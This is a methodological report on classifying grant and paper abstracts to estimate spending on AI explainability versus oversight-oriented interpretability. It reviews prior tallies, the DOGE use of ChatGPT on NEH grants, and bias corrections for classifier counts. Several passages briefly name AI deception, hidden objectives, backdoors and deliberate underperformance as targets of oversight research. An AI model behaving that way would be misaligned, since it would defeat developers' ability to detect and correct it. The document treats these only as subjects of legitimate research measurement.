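An older experiment suggests that dividing abstracts by purpose will be harder than finding them by subject. Freyman, Byrnes and Alexander (2016), in *Machine-learning-based classification of research grant award records*, tried to tag NSF awards both by scientific discipline and by socio-economic objective, meaning the benefit the research is supposed to bring to society, such as better health.

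Freyman and colleagues used no labelled abstracts. According to their earlier conference abstract, they built a profile for each tag from associated terms in outside reference works. (They call the profile a "language model", in an older sense than the one applied to ChatGPT.) They sorted the abstracts into 200 clusters and the vocabulary into another 200, measured how heavily each cluster of abstracts used each cluster of terms, and compared the results with the profiles. They checked the tags against the directorate, division and programme in NSF's records, which they had kept out of the tagging.

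The discipline tags were reasonably accurate, but precision and recall for socio-economic objectives were relatively poor. Freyman and colleagues attributed this to the objectives' profiles, which were sparse and badly formed. That is plausible, because two teams that both want safer hospitals may use hardly any of the same words if one builds sensors and the other studies night shifts.

Oversight is also a purpose, and it raises the same difficulty. A classifier that learned to recognize oversight from the Tübingen team's plans for probes and steering might well miss LawZero's system, which reasons in ordinary language.

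This experiment is still weak evidence against classifying by purpose with current tools. Freyman and colleagues described each objective with a list of terms, but a purpose is much easier to state in a sentence. They also compared whole clusters of abstracts with the profiles. NSF funds such varied work that, with only 200 clusters, abstracts on loan explanations and deception probes would probably have ended up in the same cluster. A prompted classifier avoids both problems because it takes definitions written as sentences and classifies each abstract separately.

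CSET's results for prompted classification are encouraging, although the team tested it on classifying papers by subject. Aiken and colleagues first prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize a paper's title and abstract in one sentence, covering the motivation, the problem and the methods. In a second prompt, they gave the model that summary and asked whether the paper was relevant to developing large language models, to designing and making chips, or to neither.

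| Classifier | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (ETO) | Trained | 73.1% | 79.8% | 76.3% |
| Cybersecurity (Aiken and colleagues) | Trained | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| Language-model development (Aiken and colleagues) | Prompted | 88% | 100% | 93% |
| Chip design and fabrication (Aiken and colleagues) | Prompted | 86% | 73% | 79% |

Each classifier had a different subject and a different test sample, so the rows don't show that prompting beats training. An analyst should also be cautious about the perfect recall for language-model papers, which can easily happen when a random sample contains only a few relevant papers. The chip figures may be a better guide to how a classifier would perform on a subject with unclear boundaries.

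The summary step would be risky with NSF grants because their abstracts often open with public benefits. A model asked for the motivation in one sentence could easily choose those benefits and omit the half-sentence about hidden backdoors, so the second prompt would not include it. Classifying the whole abstract is safer for grants.

### Four classes and two prompts

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the closest published attempt to separate explainability from safety. To study how safety research treats harm to Black communities, Silva and Oduro first had to decide which papers were safety research. They used titles and abstracts to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025 into four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, "reliability and eXplainable AI", and general machine learning. They put reliability and explainability for narrow or deployed models in a separate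 class so that ordinary improvements in reliability wouldn't inflate the safety count.

Their boundaries differ from those in the coding rule above. The table's third column applies that rule to the same kinds of research.

| Kind of research | Silva and Oduro's class | Result under the coding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for people whom a decision affects | AI ethics | Explainability |
| After-the-fact explanations of a narrow or deployed model | Reliability and explainable AI | Explainability, if users, affected people or regulators receive them |
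| General study of how models represent things or reason | AI safety | Other purpose, or cannot tell |
| Study of internals to catch deception | AI safety | Oversight-oriented interpretability |

The third row makes the biggest difference. Silva and Oduro put interpretability in the safety class if it gives general insight into how models work, even toy models. Ziyu Yao's study of how language models write code would presumably go there. Of the 2,182 papers in their final safety class, 761 have interpretability as their main topic, compared with 18 for monitoring and 14 for scheming and deception. The 761 is not a count of oversight-oriented interpretability, because some of those papers have no oversight purpose and a paper on deception probes might have been put under any of the three topics.

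In the first of two classification stages, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assigned each paper to a class, with a confidence level and a short justification. Silva and Oduro set this stage up to favour recall, because a later stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but couldn't recover one that was lost. When it was unclear whether a paper belonged in ethics or safety, the model had to choose one of those two classes and record low confidence. This stage left 5,202 candidates for ethics and 3,172 for safety.

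In the second stage, a version of the same model coded only the candidates, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of borderline cases. The model rated whether safety (or ethics) was a side note, a goal equal to others or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the candidates rated as side notes, which removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates. Using the long prompt only on candidates cost about 81% less than using it on everything.

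Grant analysts could copy most of this design, but not the way the two stages fit together. If the model thought in the second stage that a safety paper belonged under explainability, the program recorded that opinion but couldn't change the paper's class. The second stage never read the papers that the first had placed under explainability. For grants, the short first prompt should ask only whether a team is trying to find out how an AI model reaches its outputs, and leave the choice between explainability and oversight to the longer second prompt.

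Silva and Oduro limited the title and abstract to 2,000 characters. That is enough for most conference papers, but the same limit could cut the technical sentences off the end of a longer NSF abstract.

### Agreement between models

To test their labels, Silva and Oduro gave the same prompts to a second language model, Google's Gemma 4. They ran the first stage on 400 papers, 100 from each of the four classes, and weighted the results to represent the full collection. The two models assigned the same class to 95% of papers, with a kappa of 0.85.

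Agreement of 95% is good, but safety is a small part of the collection. The other 5% represents nearly 3,500 papers, more than all the safety candidates combined. Silva and Oduro don't report how many of these disagreements were between safety and explainability, so the error rate for distinguishing the two is unknown.

In the second stage, the models agreed least on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. They gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, partly because 77% of the papers passed, which makes chance agreement high. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.79. Even so, Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label. It is also the label most similar to one based on purpose, because a coder who asks why a team wants to interpret a model has to decide whether a remark about safety describes a real aim.

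One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed and made 131 decisions about 124 papers. These decisions matched the main model's label in 96 cases (73%). They matched in 29 of 34 cases on whether a paper was more than a side note, but in only 12 of 30 on whether the first stage should have kept a paper. In all 18 other cases, the main model had kept a paper it should have removed, such as one on the security of a narrow model. Errors of this kind are preferable because the first stage was designed to keep doubtful papers.

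Silva and Oduro acknowledge that nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed. Two models that follow the same prompt can easily make the same mistake, especially when it comes from the prompt. If the prompt defines all research on model internals as safety research, both models will label Yao's project that way. Agreement between models therefore can't replace a random sample labelled by people.

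Silva and Oduro also compared their classes with Roytburg and Miller's, including for 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had categorised as explainability. Silva and Oduro's first stage put about 153 of these under reliability and explainable AI, 66 under safety, 63 under ethics and 62 under general machine learning. This is the closest their results come to testing the boundary. It suggests that an existing "explainability" label is a poor guide to what a paper is for, though it doesn't show which classification was right, because the two teams used different definitions. An analyst who excluded everything with that label would have lost the 66 papers that Silva and Oduro's first stage put under safety.

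### Language models and NSF abstracts

Researchers have also begun to use language models on grant abstracts, but for other questions. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) starts from 8,715 NSF education awards made between 1990 and 2020. Before classification, the researchers deleted administrative text and set aside 73 awards: 41 had no abstract, 19 had fewer than 40 substantive words left, and 13 contained only administrative descriptions. They prompted the model to classify each proposal by its "primary intellectual purpose rather than isolated terms".

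That instruction is worth copying. It addresses the weakness of keyword queries and might stop a model from classifying the psycholinguistics award as AI alignment. However, the model also had to choose exactly one category for every award. Without a "cannot tell" option, it has to guess when an abstract is vague. Removing empty and very short abstracts beforehand doesn't solve this, because some longer abstracts, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric's, are also vague.

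*NSF-SciFy* (2025) extracts scientific claims and "investigation proposals" (statements of what a team intends to study) from NSF abstracts. Anthropic's Claude did the extraction with high precision in every area of research but lower recall, meaning that the statements it extracted were usually correct but it left some out. A model asked for the phrase behind a label may have the same weakness. The phrases it returns will usually be real evidence, but it may overlook a brief mention of a second purpose and so miss some awards that should be labeled "both".

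A language model can also help to invent the categories. In *Using Artificial Intuition in Distinct, Minimalist Classification of Scientific Abstracts*, Ranka, Morstatter and colleagues (2025) used one to create labels from NSF abstracts, then tried the labels on abstracts from China's main science foundation. They wanted to overcome the scarcity of clues in abstracts and the tendency of automatic labels to overlap. Their method could work well for mapping what a funder supports. It is less suitable for a spending estimate, because the analyst has already decided which distinction matters and a model grouping similar abstracts may not find it. Ranka and colleagues write that experts sort such texts with ease, which may be true of research topics, but CSET's researchers disagreed on one article in four when the category was AI safety.

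### A chatbot and 1,162 humanities grants

The US government has already used a chatbot to sort grants in bulk. In March 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, began looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Several scholarly groups sued, and in May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) described the procedure in its opinion.

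NEH's staff had already rated the grants for their connection to DEI, among other subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted to find more DEI-related grants among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted the short descriptions in NEH's spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asked the same question about each: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way.

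He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. He also didn't ask about a project's purpose or methods. One project aimed to use imaging at many wavelengths of light to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the project was described as offering insight into Jewish thought from two thousand years ago.

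"Relate at all" is the most damaging part of the prompt. It favours recall more strongly than Silva and Oduro's first stage, and no second stage removed the side notes. If an analyst used the same wording to screen abstracts for AI oversight, a model could reasonably classify nearly every grant on explainable AI as related. The court's examples aren't a random sample, so they don't provide an error rate, but they illustrate the errors that a low threshold and a missing definition can cause.

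The government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants. DOGE's staff didn't read the applications, and the court found no "meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. According to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Those grounds would apply no matter how accurate ChatGPT's labels had been.

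In a passage quoted by SDNY Blog, the judge rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. The judge's reason was that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Analysts who publish a spending estimate have far less power over anyone's grant, but they are responsible for their labels in the same way. They should publish the prompt, the model's name and version, and the date of the run with their results.

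### A prompt for explainability and oversight

The prompt below follows the coding rule for human readers and requires the model to copy out the deciding phrases before it chooses a label. Silva and Oduro did something similar when they coded how papers dealt with race, making their model first copy the shortest relevant phrase from the abstract. A program can then check that each copied phrase occurs in the abstract and send the award to a human reader if one doesn't. A phrase that does occur can still be bad evidence, so somebody should also read the phrases for a sample of the awards.

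As in the coding rule, a model that answers "cannot tell" must name the missing fact. The analyst should track how often the model gives that answer, since a model that never does is probably guessing.

The funder's standard sentences, the award amount and the investigators' names should be removed before classification, as they should be for human readers. Running the prompt twice on the same abstracts will show how stable the labels are, and a person should read any abstract whose label changes.

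Nobody has yet measured this prompt's errors. A test on hand-labelled abstracts needs a fair number of oversight awards to estimate recall precisely. If the test contains 30 and the classifier finds 24, the measured recall is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 63% and 90%.

```
Read the title and abstract of one research grant. Label the grant by
what the team plans to do and why. Do not rely on single words such as
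"safe", "trustworthy", "oversight" or "explainable".
```

Explainability research makes a model's outputs understandable to users, affected people or regulators. Oversight-oriented interpretability research looks inside a model so that developers, auditors or overseers can find or correct behaviour that ordinary testing might miss, such as deception, hidden objectives, backdoors and deliberate underperformance. Ordinary inaccuracy does not count. "Inside" means weights, activations, or the intermediate steps a system produces on the way to an answer.

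A prompted classifier can label each abstract in steps. It first checks whether the team tries to find out, or make visible, how an AI model reaches its outputs, and chooses OFF-TOPIC if not. Otherwise, it copies word for word the shortest phrase that shows an oversight purpose, as defined in the prompt, and the shortest phrase that shows that users, affected people or regulators will receive an explanation. It writes NONE for either phrase it can't find. It looks first at sentences about what the team will do, and marks phrases from them PLAN. It uses a sentence about hoped-for benefits only if the sentence names a user and a specific use, and marks that phrase BENEFIT. The label is OVERSIGHT if the abstract has only the first kind of phrase, EXPLAINABILITY if it has only the second, and BOTH if it has a separate phrase for each. If it has neither, the label is OTHER PURPOSE when the abstract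 states a different, specific purpose, and CANNOT TELL when it states no purpose or only a vague one. The classifier must not guess when the abstract lacks a fact it needs. CANNOT TELL is then a correct answer, and the classifier must name the missing fact.

ANSWER IN THIS FORM
Oversight phrase:
PLAN or BENEFIT:
Explanation phrase:
PLAN or BENEFIT:
Label:
Missing fact (for CANNOT TELL only):

TITLE: [insert title]
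ABSTRACT: [insert full abstract]
```

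## How existing counts of AI safety research treated explainability

An analyst can avoid classifying thousands of abstracts by borrowing a figure from a tally, a published count of papers, grants or money by research topic. Several tallies cover AI safety or a neighbouring subject such as trustworthy AI, but their compilers treated explainability differently and rarely explained why. The same percentage for "interpretability" can therefore refer to quite different research.

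### Tallies that merge the two kinds of research

The closest precedent for a count of public grants is the Federation of American Scientists' study of NSF's computing directorate, which covers fiscal years 2018 to 2022. NSF had called trustworthy AI a priority but had not published how much it spent on the subject. Programmes devoted to it accounted for about $20 million a year of the nearly $800 million that NSF spent on AI research and development. The Federation's analysts wanted to know how much of the rest also went to trustworthy AI.

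The analysts searched NSF's online award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "NLP" (natural language processing). They preferred including irrelevant awards to missing relevant ones, so the search returned about 1,000 awards a year, many with little connection to AI. They gave each award a random number and kept the 100 lowest from each year, for a sample of 500 abstracts out of about 5,000. They then read each title and abstract and chose a primary research direction, adding a second or third if the project seemed to have several aims. The categories were interpretability/explainability, robustness/safety, fairness, privacy, capabilities, applications of AI to other subjects, and "other" for awards unrelated to AI.

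When projects were classified by primary direction, robustness/safety received about 6% of AI funds, and interpretability/explainability and fairness received about 2% each. None of these shares had a clear trend. Privacy grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, although the study's opening summary gives the rise as 0.1% to about 5%. The four areas together usually received between 10% and 15% of AI funds. All projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI received about 18% over the five years.

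The merged category probably comes from the definition of trustworthy AI that the analysts relied on most. That definition, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic. The analysts put a project in this category if it aimed to improve understanding of how AI systems make decisions, whether by interpreting existing models or by training new ones that are easier to interpret.

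The analysts' example is a project that finds which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm more likely to score it well. These are input features, which a team could identify by submitting altered résumés and watching the scores. By the coding rule above, the project would be explainability if job applicants or a regulator received the results. The example has no stated recipient, so the strict label is "cannot tell". The project certainly isn't oversight-oriented interpretability, and since it is the category's only example, the analysts may not have had oversight much in mind.

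Oversight projects could also have been counted in other categories. The robustness/safety category includes research that identifies potential risks and ways a system might fail. A project that inspected a network's weights for backdoors would fit there at least as well as under interpretability. The share of oversight-oriented interpretability could therefore exceed the 2% figure.

The 2% figure also rests on very few awards. If interpretability grants were of average size, 2% of the funds corresponds to at most ten of the 500 abstracts, and probably fewer, since some weren't about AI. With ten cases, sampling error alone would allow a true share of anywhere from about 1% to nearly 4%. The analysts thought a larger sample was unlikely to shift the proportions much, which is reasonable for a category like capabilities but optimistic for one as small as interpretability. Dividing ten awards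 between explainability and oversight would give a very poor estimate of the mix.

The analysts acknowledged all this and asked readers to treat their figures cautiously. They also released the list of sampled grants with their labels. Someone could use the rule above to recode every grant marked as interpretability, whether as a primary or a lesser aim. Reading the robustness grants as well would catch oversight projects that had been labeled as robustness.

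The result would be mainly of historical interest. NSF issued its call for safe learning-enabled systems in 2023, after the study period ended, and the eight awards coded by hand above all date from 2024 or later. The analysts recommended that NSF pay specific attention to large models such as GPT-4, but their categories don't distinguish research on those models from research on a résumé ranker.

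Toner and Acharya (2022) merged the two kinds of research more explicitly in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They defined interpretability research as helping people understand the inner workings of machine-learning models, and added in a note that it is sometimes called "explainability". They treated it as one of three areas of AI safety, along with robustness and reward learning, in which a model learns what its objective should be, often from people.

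They counted papers, not grants, using a map of scientific literature that CSET had built by grouping papers by their citations. Their keywords for interpretability were "interpretab*", "explainab*" and "transparency". They kept clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword from any of the three areas or from a short general list. That left 42 clusters. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters, then read a random sample of titles and abstracts and discarded clusters where less than 40% of the papers looked relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

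Two of the eight concerned interpretability. The larger had 3,521 papers on a range of techniques, and Toner and Acharya judged about 86% of them relevant. The other had 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks, and about 79% were relevant. Each percentage could be off by about ten points. That gives roughly 4,200 relevant papers in total, where "relevant" means only that the research makes AI systems easier to understand.

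These clusters show signs of both purposes. The most cited paper by far, Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), introduced a way to see what happens deep inside an image-recognition network. But when Toner and Acharya discuss why the European Union came a close second to the United States in this area, they point to the debate over whether the EU's 2016 data protection law creates a "right to explanation". They suggest that the prospect of such a duty may have sped up European research. If so, part of what they counted as growth in AI safety came from people preparing to explain decisions to those affected.

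Citations don't separate these purposes well. A team that explains scans to radiologists and a team that searches a network for backdoors both have good reason to cite Zeiler and Fergus, so the map may well place their papers together.

Toner and Acharya left out some clusters that would be more interesting to an analyst of oversight today. One had 548 papers on language processing, including work on how neural networks represent language. They estimated that 16% of it was relevant but called that figure especially tentative, because it was hard to distinguish work on understanding these models from work on simply improving them. Funders now support research on language models' internals for oversight, so reusing the 2022 boundary might exclude some of that research.

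Without the two interpretability clusters, Toner and Acharya's total would fall by a third, to 10,193 papers. They compared their eight clusters with more than 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, and concluded that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. On those numbers, the share is about 0.8% with the interpretability clusters and 0.5% without them. Neither figure is exact, because every cluster included a few papers that weren't about safety.

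The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives a newer merged count. Its staff used keywords to find 1,521 papers on "responsible AI" among those accepted at six conferences in 2025, and put 405 of them under "transparency and explainability". This was the largest of their four subtopics in 2023, with 393 papers against 276 for "security and safety", but by 2025 security and safety had grown to 641.

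Removing the transparency and explainability subtopic would cut the total number of papers by between 11% and 27%. The range is wide because a paper can belong to more than one subtopic, and any of the subtopic's 405 papers that also belong to another would still be counted. The four subtopic counts add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the number of papers, so at most 235 of the 405 belong to another subtopic and at least 170 do not.

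Stanford HAI defines explainability as the ability to give an "understandable, context-appropriate rationale for system outputs". In its example, a fraud-detection tool shows investigators why it raised an alert and tells merchants in plain language why it flagged a transaction. This definition closely matches this report's use of the word. The index's separate entry for auditability covers records, such as training scripts and logs, that an auditor can use to reconstruct how a system was developed. Its entry for human oversight covers people who review and overturn a system's decisions. None of these definitions mentions examining activations for hidden behaviour.

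The keywords are broader than the definitions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) lists the terms used for the previous edition's count. The list puts "interpretability" and "interpretable models" in the same category as "explainability", "outcome explanation" and "human-understandable decisions". A paper that uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" would match that category, even if its purpose was to catch a deceptive model. If its abstract also contained "safety", it would match the security list too. A paper on probes for deception that never used the word "interpretability" might match only the security list, or nothing.

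Some of the other terms are loose. "Causality" and "causal reasoning" are both on the transparency list, and "xAI" is both an abbreviation and the name of a company. "Audit" is on the transparency list, while "audits" is on the security list. People then checked the matching papers by hand, which should have removed most of the accidental matches. But they were checking whether papers belonged in "transparency and explainability", so they had no reason to separate a paper on explanations for merchants from one on searching for hidden objectives.

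The counts of papers described earlier, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, Strauss and colleagues, and Roytburg and Miller, also merge the two.

### A tally of internals research alone

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) has no category for explainability. It covers 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The term refers to building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Nineteen of the papers (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability. The only larger category was improving human feedback, with 31.

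The restriction to large-scale risks is the main reason the count leaves out explainability. Delaney and colleagues judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract, reading further if unsure, before assigning it to a category. A paper on explaining loan decisions would probably have failed this test. They define mechanistic interpretability as developing tools that turn a model's weights into human concepts describing its beliefs and reasoning. Their reasons for wanting such tools all concern oversight. Developers could use the tools to learn whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what its goals are and whether it is being deceptive.

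Those are reasons to support the field, and they may not be the motivation for an individual paper. The 19 could include basic research on how models represent things, which the coding rule would set aside. The tally could also miss relevant work, because Delaney and colleagues assigned each paper only to the category that fitted it best. For example, a lie detector that reads activations would also fit "Honest AI", a separate category of three papers on making systems communicate their beliefs accurately, and could have been counted there instead of among the 19.

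Anthropic had a large influence on the 24%. Delaney and colleagues write that it produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but elsewhere they give a total of 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, in which a coding error excluded some papers. By either total, Anthropic published most of this research. They suggest that this may have more to do with Anthropic's values and history than with the commercial incentives of AI companies in general.

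Explainability comes up in their discussion of those incentives. Several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable in some contexts, and Delaney and colleagues expected compliance would probably need significant advances in interpretability. An AI company might then invest in interpretability to get ahead of its competitors, or avoid it for fear of encouraging burdensome rules. The link between explainability and interpretability research is weaker than this implies, because a lender can produce a counterfactual explanation without examining the model's internals. A rule that required more than a counterfactual explanation would strengthen the link.

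Delaney and colleagues drew on Toner and Acharya's paper, among other sources, to choose their categories. In the two years between the papers, the heading "interpretability" narrowed from everything that makes AI easier to understand to the study of a model's internals. The two counts therefore cover different subjects, and comparing them would not measure growth in interpretability research.

Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They also thought academics might be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, since it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. Both points make their tally relevant to public funding, but it contains no grants. They also deliberately left out research that companies share in forms other than papers.

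### A tally with explainable AI outside safety

The largest count to separate explainable AI (XAI) from safety is a public tracker of papers accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted all 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (meaning misalignment and risks from frontier models), ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a class that combined truthfulness, reliability and XAI. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

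It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. "Monitoring" had 53, "scheming and deception" 34 and "control" 9. The tally therefore includes work on model internals as safety but excludes explainable AI. Silva and Oduro drew much the same boundary.

An analyst who considers interpretability too remote from safety could remove all 657 papers. That would leave 1,671, and safety's share would fall from 4.2% to 3.0%. Another analyst might follow the Observatory and add explainable AI to the total. Both changes fit in one formula:

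$$\text{safety share} = \frac{2{,}328 - a + b}{55{,}794}$$

Here *a* is the number of interpretability papers removed and *b* the number of explainable-AI papers added. Every 1,000 papers added would raise the share by about 1.8 percentage points, so an analyst who kept all the interpretability papers and added a hypothetical 1,000 on explainable AI would report 6.0%, twice the figure reported by an analyst who removed the interpretability papers. The tracker's labels for every paper are public, so anyone can count the class that contains explainable AI. But that class also includes papers on truthfulness and reliability, so the count would overstate *b* unless someone separated them out first. The count might also miss papers on explanations for people affected by a decision, if the model labelled those papers as ethics.

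The right value of *a* for oversight-oriented interpretability is probably between zero and 657. Some of the interpretability papers must be general studies of how models work, with no plan to detect unwanted behaviour. The creators also had the model score how centrally each paper addressed safety on a seven-point rubric, and they publish its reasoning. A researcher could read the reasoning for a random sample of the 657 and estimate how many have an oversight purpose. Papers under "monitoring" and "scheming and deception" would need the same check, because each paper is assigned only one topic.

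The creators warn that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields, including XAI, is "inherently fuzzy", and they adjusted the prompt until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. That is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but it doesn't measure precision or recall. They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but gave this up because language models judged it badly and even people's judgements could contradict each other. Oversight is a somewhat easier purpose to recognise, though an analyst can expect some of the same problems.

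The tracker also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to any of the safety organisations, programmes and funders on a list. Only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved had such a link. The tracker's creators concluded that most of the field's growth was coming from researchers outside the dedicated safety community. Many of those researchers presumably work at universities and are partly funded by ordinary public grants, in which case a count limited to specialised safety programmes would miss them. This is only indirect evidence about public funding, because the creators estimate that they overlooked about 10% of the affiliations, and a funder that wasn't on their list wouldn't appear at all.

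### Similar shares and different trends

Interpretability has a similar share in four of these five tallies, although each counts a different set of papers. It is 24% of the company papers, 28% of the tracker's safety papers and 33% of the papers in Toner and Acharya's clusters, while transparency and explainability apply to 27% of Stanford's responsible-AI papers. The similarity is mostly coincidence, since Stanford's category includes explanations for merchants and the company papers probably include none, so it does not independently confirm that about a quarter of safety research is interpretability. The NSF study's 2% looks like an outlier only because it is a share of all AI funding. As a share of trustworthy AI, it would be between 13% and 20%.

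The trends differ far more than the shares. Stanford HAI found that responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, a share it describes as flat since 2019. The tracker's safety share at the same conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025. These findings can both be right because responsible AI includes fairness, privacy and explainability, which researchers were already studying in 2019, while the tracker counts research on frontier models and misalignment, which hardly existed at these conferences then. An analyst using the broader definition would conclude that researchers' interest had merely kept pace with AI, while one using the narrower definition would conclude that it had grown sharply.

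The two counts also differ on individual papers. The tracker counted 744 safety papers at the three conferences in 2025, but Stanford put only 641 under security and safety at all six of its conferences. If both started from the same accepted papers, at least 103 of the tracker's safety papers must be outside Stanford's safety category. Some are probably interpretability papers that Stanford filed under transparency, and its keyword search may have missed others.

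None of these figures can be used as an estimate of the share of public grants that goes to oversight-oriented interpretability. The company tally is the closest in subject, but of the five, only the NSF study measures public money.

| Source | Unit counted | Years | Rule for explainability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Funds awarded by NSF's computing directorate, from a sample of 500 abstracts | Fiscal years 2018–2022 | Merged with interpretability | About 2% of AI funds; trustworthy AI as a whole about 10–15% |
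| Toner and Acharya | Papers in eight citation clusters | Up to 2021 | Treated as another word for interpretability | 5,004 of 15,197 papers in interpretability clusters |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible-AI papers accepted at six conferences | 2025, in a series from 2019 | Merged with transparency; the previous edition's keywords also include interpretability | 405 of 1,521 papers |
| Delaney and colleagues | Safety papers from three AI companies | January 2022 to July 2024 | No category; papers had to concern large-scale risks | 19 of 80 papers on mechanistic interpretability |
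| Conference tracker | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | Outside safety, in a class with truthfulness and reliability | 2,328 of 55,794 papers on safety, including 657 on interpretability |

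## From classified abstracts to an estimate of spending

None of the published tallies gives a figure for public spending on oversight-oriented interpretability, so an analyst has to estimate it from labelled abstracts. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, point out that an algorithm can label individual cases accurately and still produce heavily biased totals. Running a classifier over a funder's awards and adding up everything it flags can therefore give a badly wrong estimate.

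### Why a raw count is biased

Suppose a database holds 5,000 AI grants, and 2% of them, or 100, fund oversight-oriented interpretability. A classifier with a recall of 80% finds 80 of these. Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also flags 98 of the other 4,900. Only 80 of the 178 flagged grants are correct, a precision of 45%. An analyst who reports 178 grants overstates the true count of 100 by 78%.

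Even a 2% false-positive rate matters here, because off-target grants outnumber on-target ones 49 to 1. The misses and false matches would cancel out only if about 9% of the grants were on target. Below that base rate the raw count is too high, and above it the count is too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern for language models that grade other models' answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Oversight-oriented interpretability probably makes up well below 9% of any general AI portfolio, so a raw count will usually overstate it.

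If the analyst knows both error rates, some algebra removes the bias. Let *π* be the base rate, *r* the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *q* the share of grants that the classifier flags. The flagged share is made up of correct and false matches:

$$q = r\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.0356 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} = 0.02$$

which is the true 2%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

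The analyst has only estimates of *r* and *f*, and a small error in *f* can badly distort the estimated number of grants when the category is rare. If readers check 200 off-target abstracts and find that the classifier flagged 4, the estimate of *f* is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 5%. The formula gives about 175 grants if *f* is 0.8% and a negative number if *f* is above 3.56%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) also describes this failure.

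The correction is safer for common categories. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. The error rates came from 164 pairs that people had checked, and the corrected results cover 65,704 pairs. The model made 3 mistakes among the 94 checked pairs that weren't similar, so its false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty might be tolerable if a third of all pairs were similar, but it would be too large for estimating a category that makes up only 2% of the total.

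### Why precision does not carry over

A classifier's precision depends on what share of the grants are on target, so multiplying the number of flagged grants by a published precision isn't a reliable substitute for the algebra. The table applies the same classifier to 5,000 grants at four base rates.

| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
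| 2% | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| 4% | 160 | 96 | 63% |
| 20% | 800 | 80 | 91% |

This is why the Observatory's 73% precision is no use for an ordinary grant database.

The same problem distorts trends. If the share of on-target grants doubles from 2% to 4% between two years, an analyst might correct both years with the first year's error figures, in which 45% of flagged grants and 0.4% of unflagged ones are on target. The estimate for the second year would then be 135 grants instead of the true 200, missing about two thirds of the growth. Meertens and colleagues prove that a larger test sample from the first year doesn't reduce this bias. They advise against using precision-based corrections on a time series without new test data for each period.

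The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 200 because recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the base rate. However, both vary with how applicants write their abstracts, which differs between years and funders.

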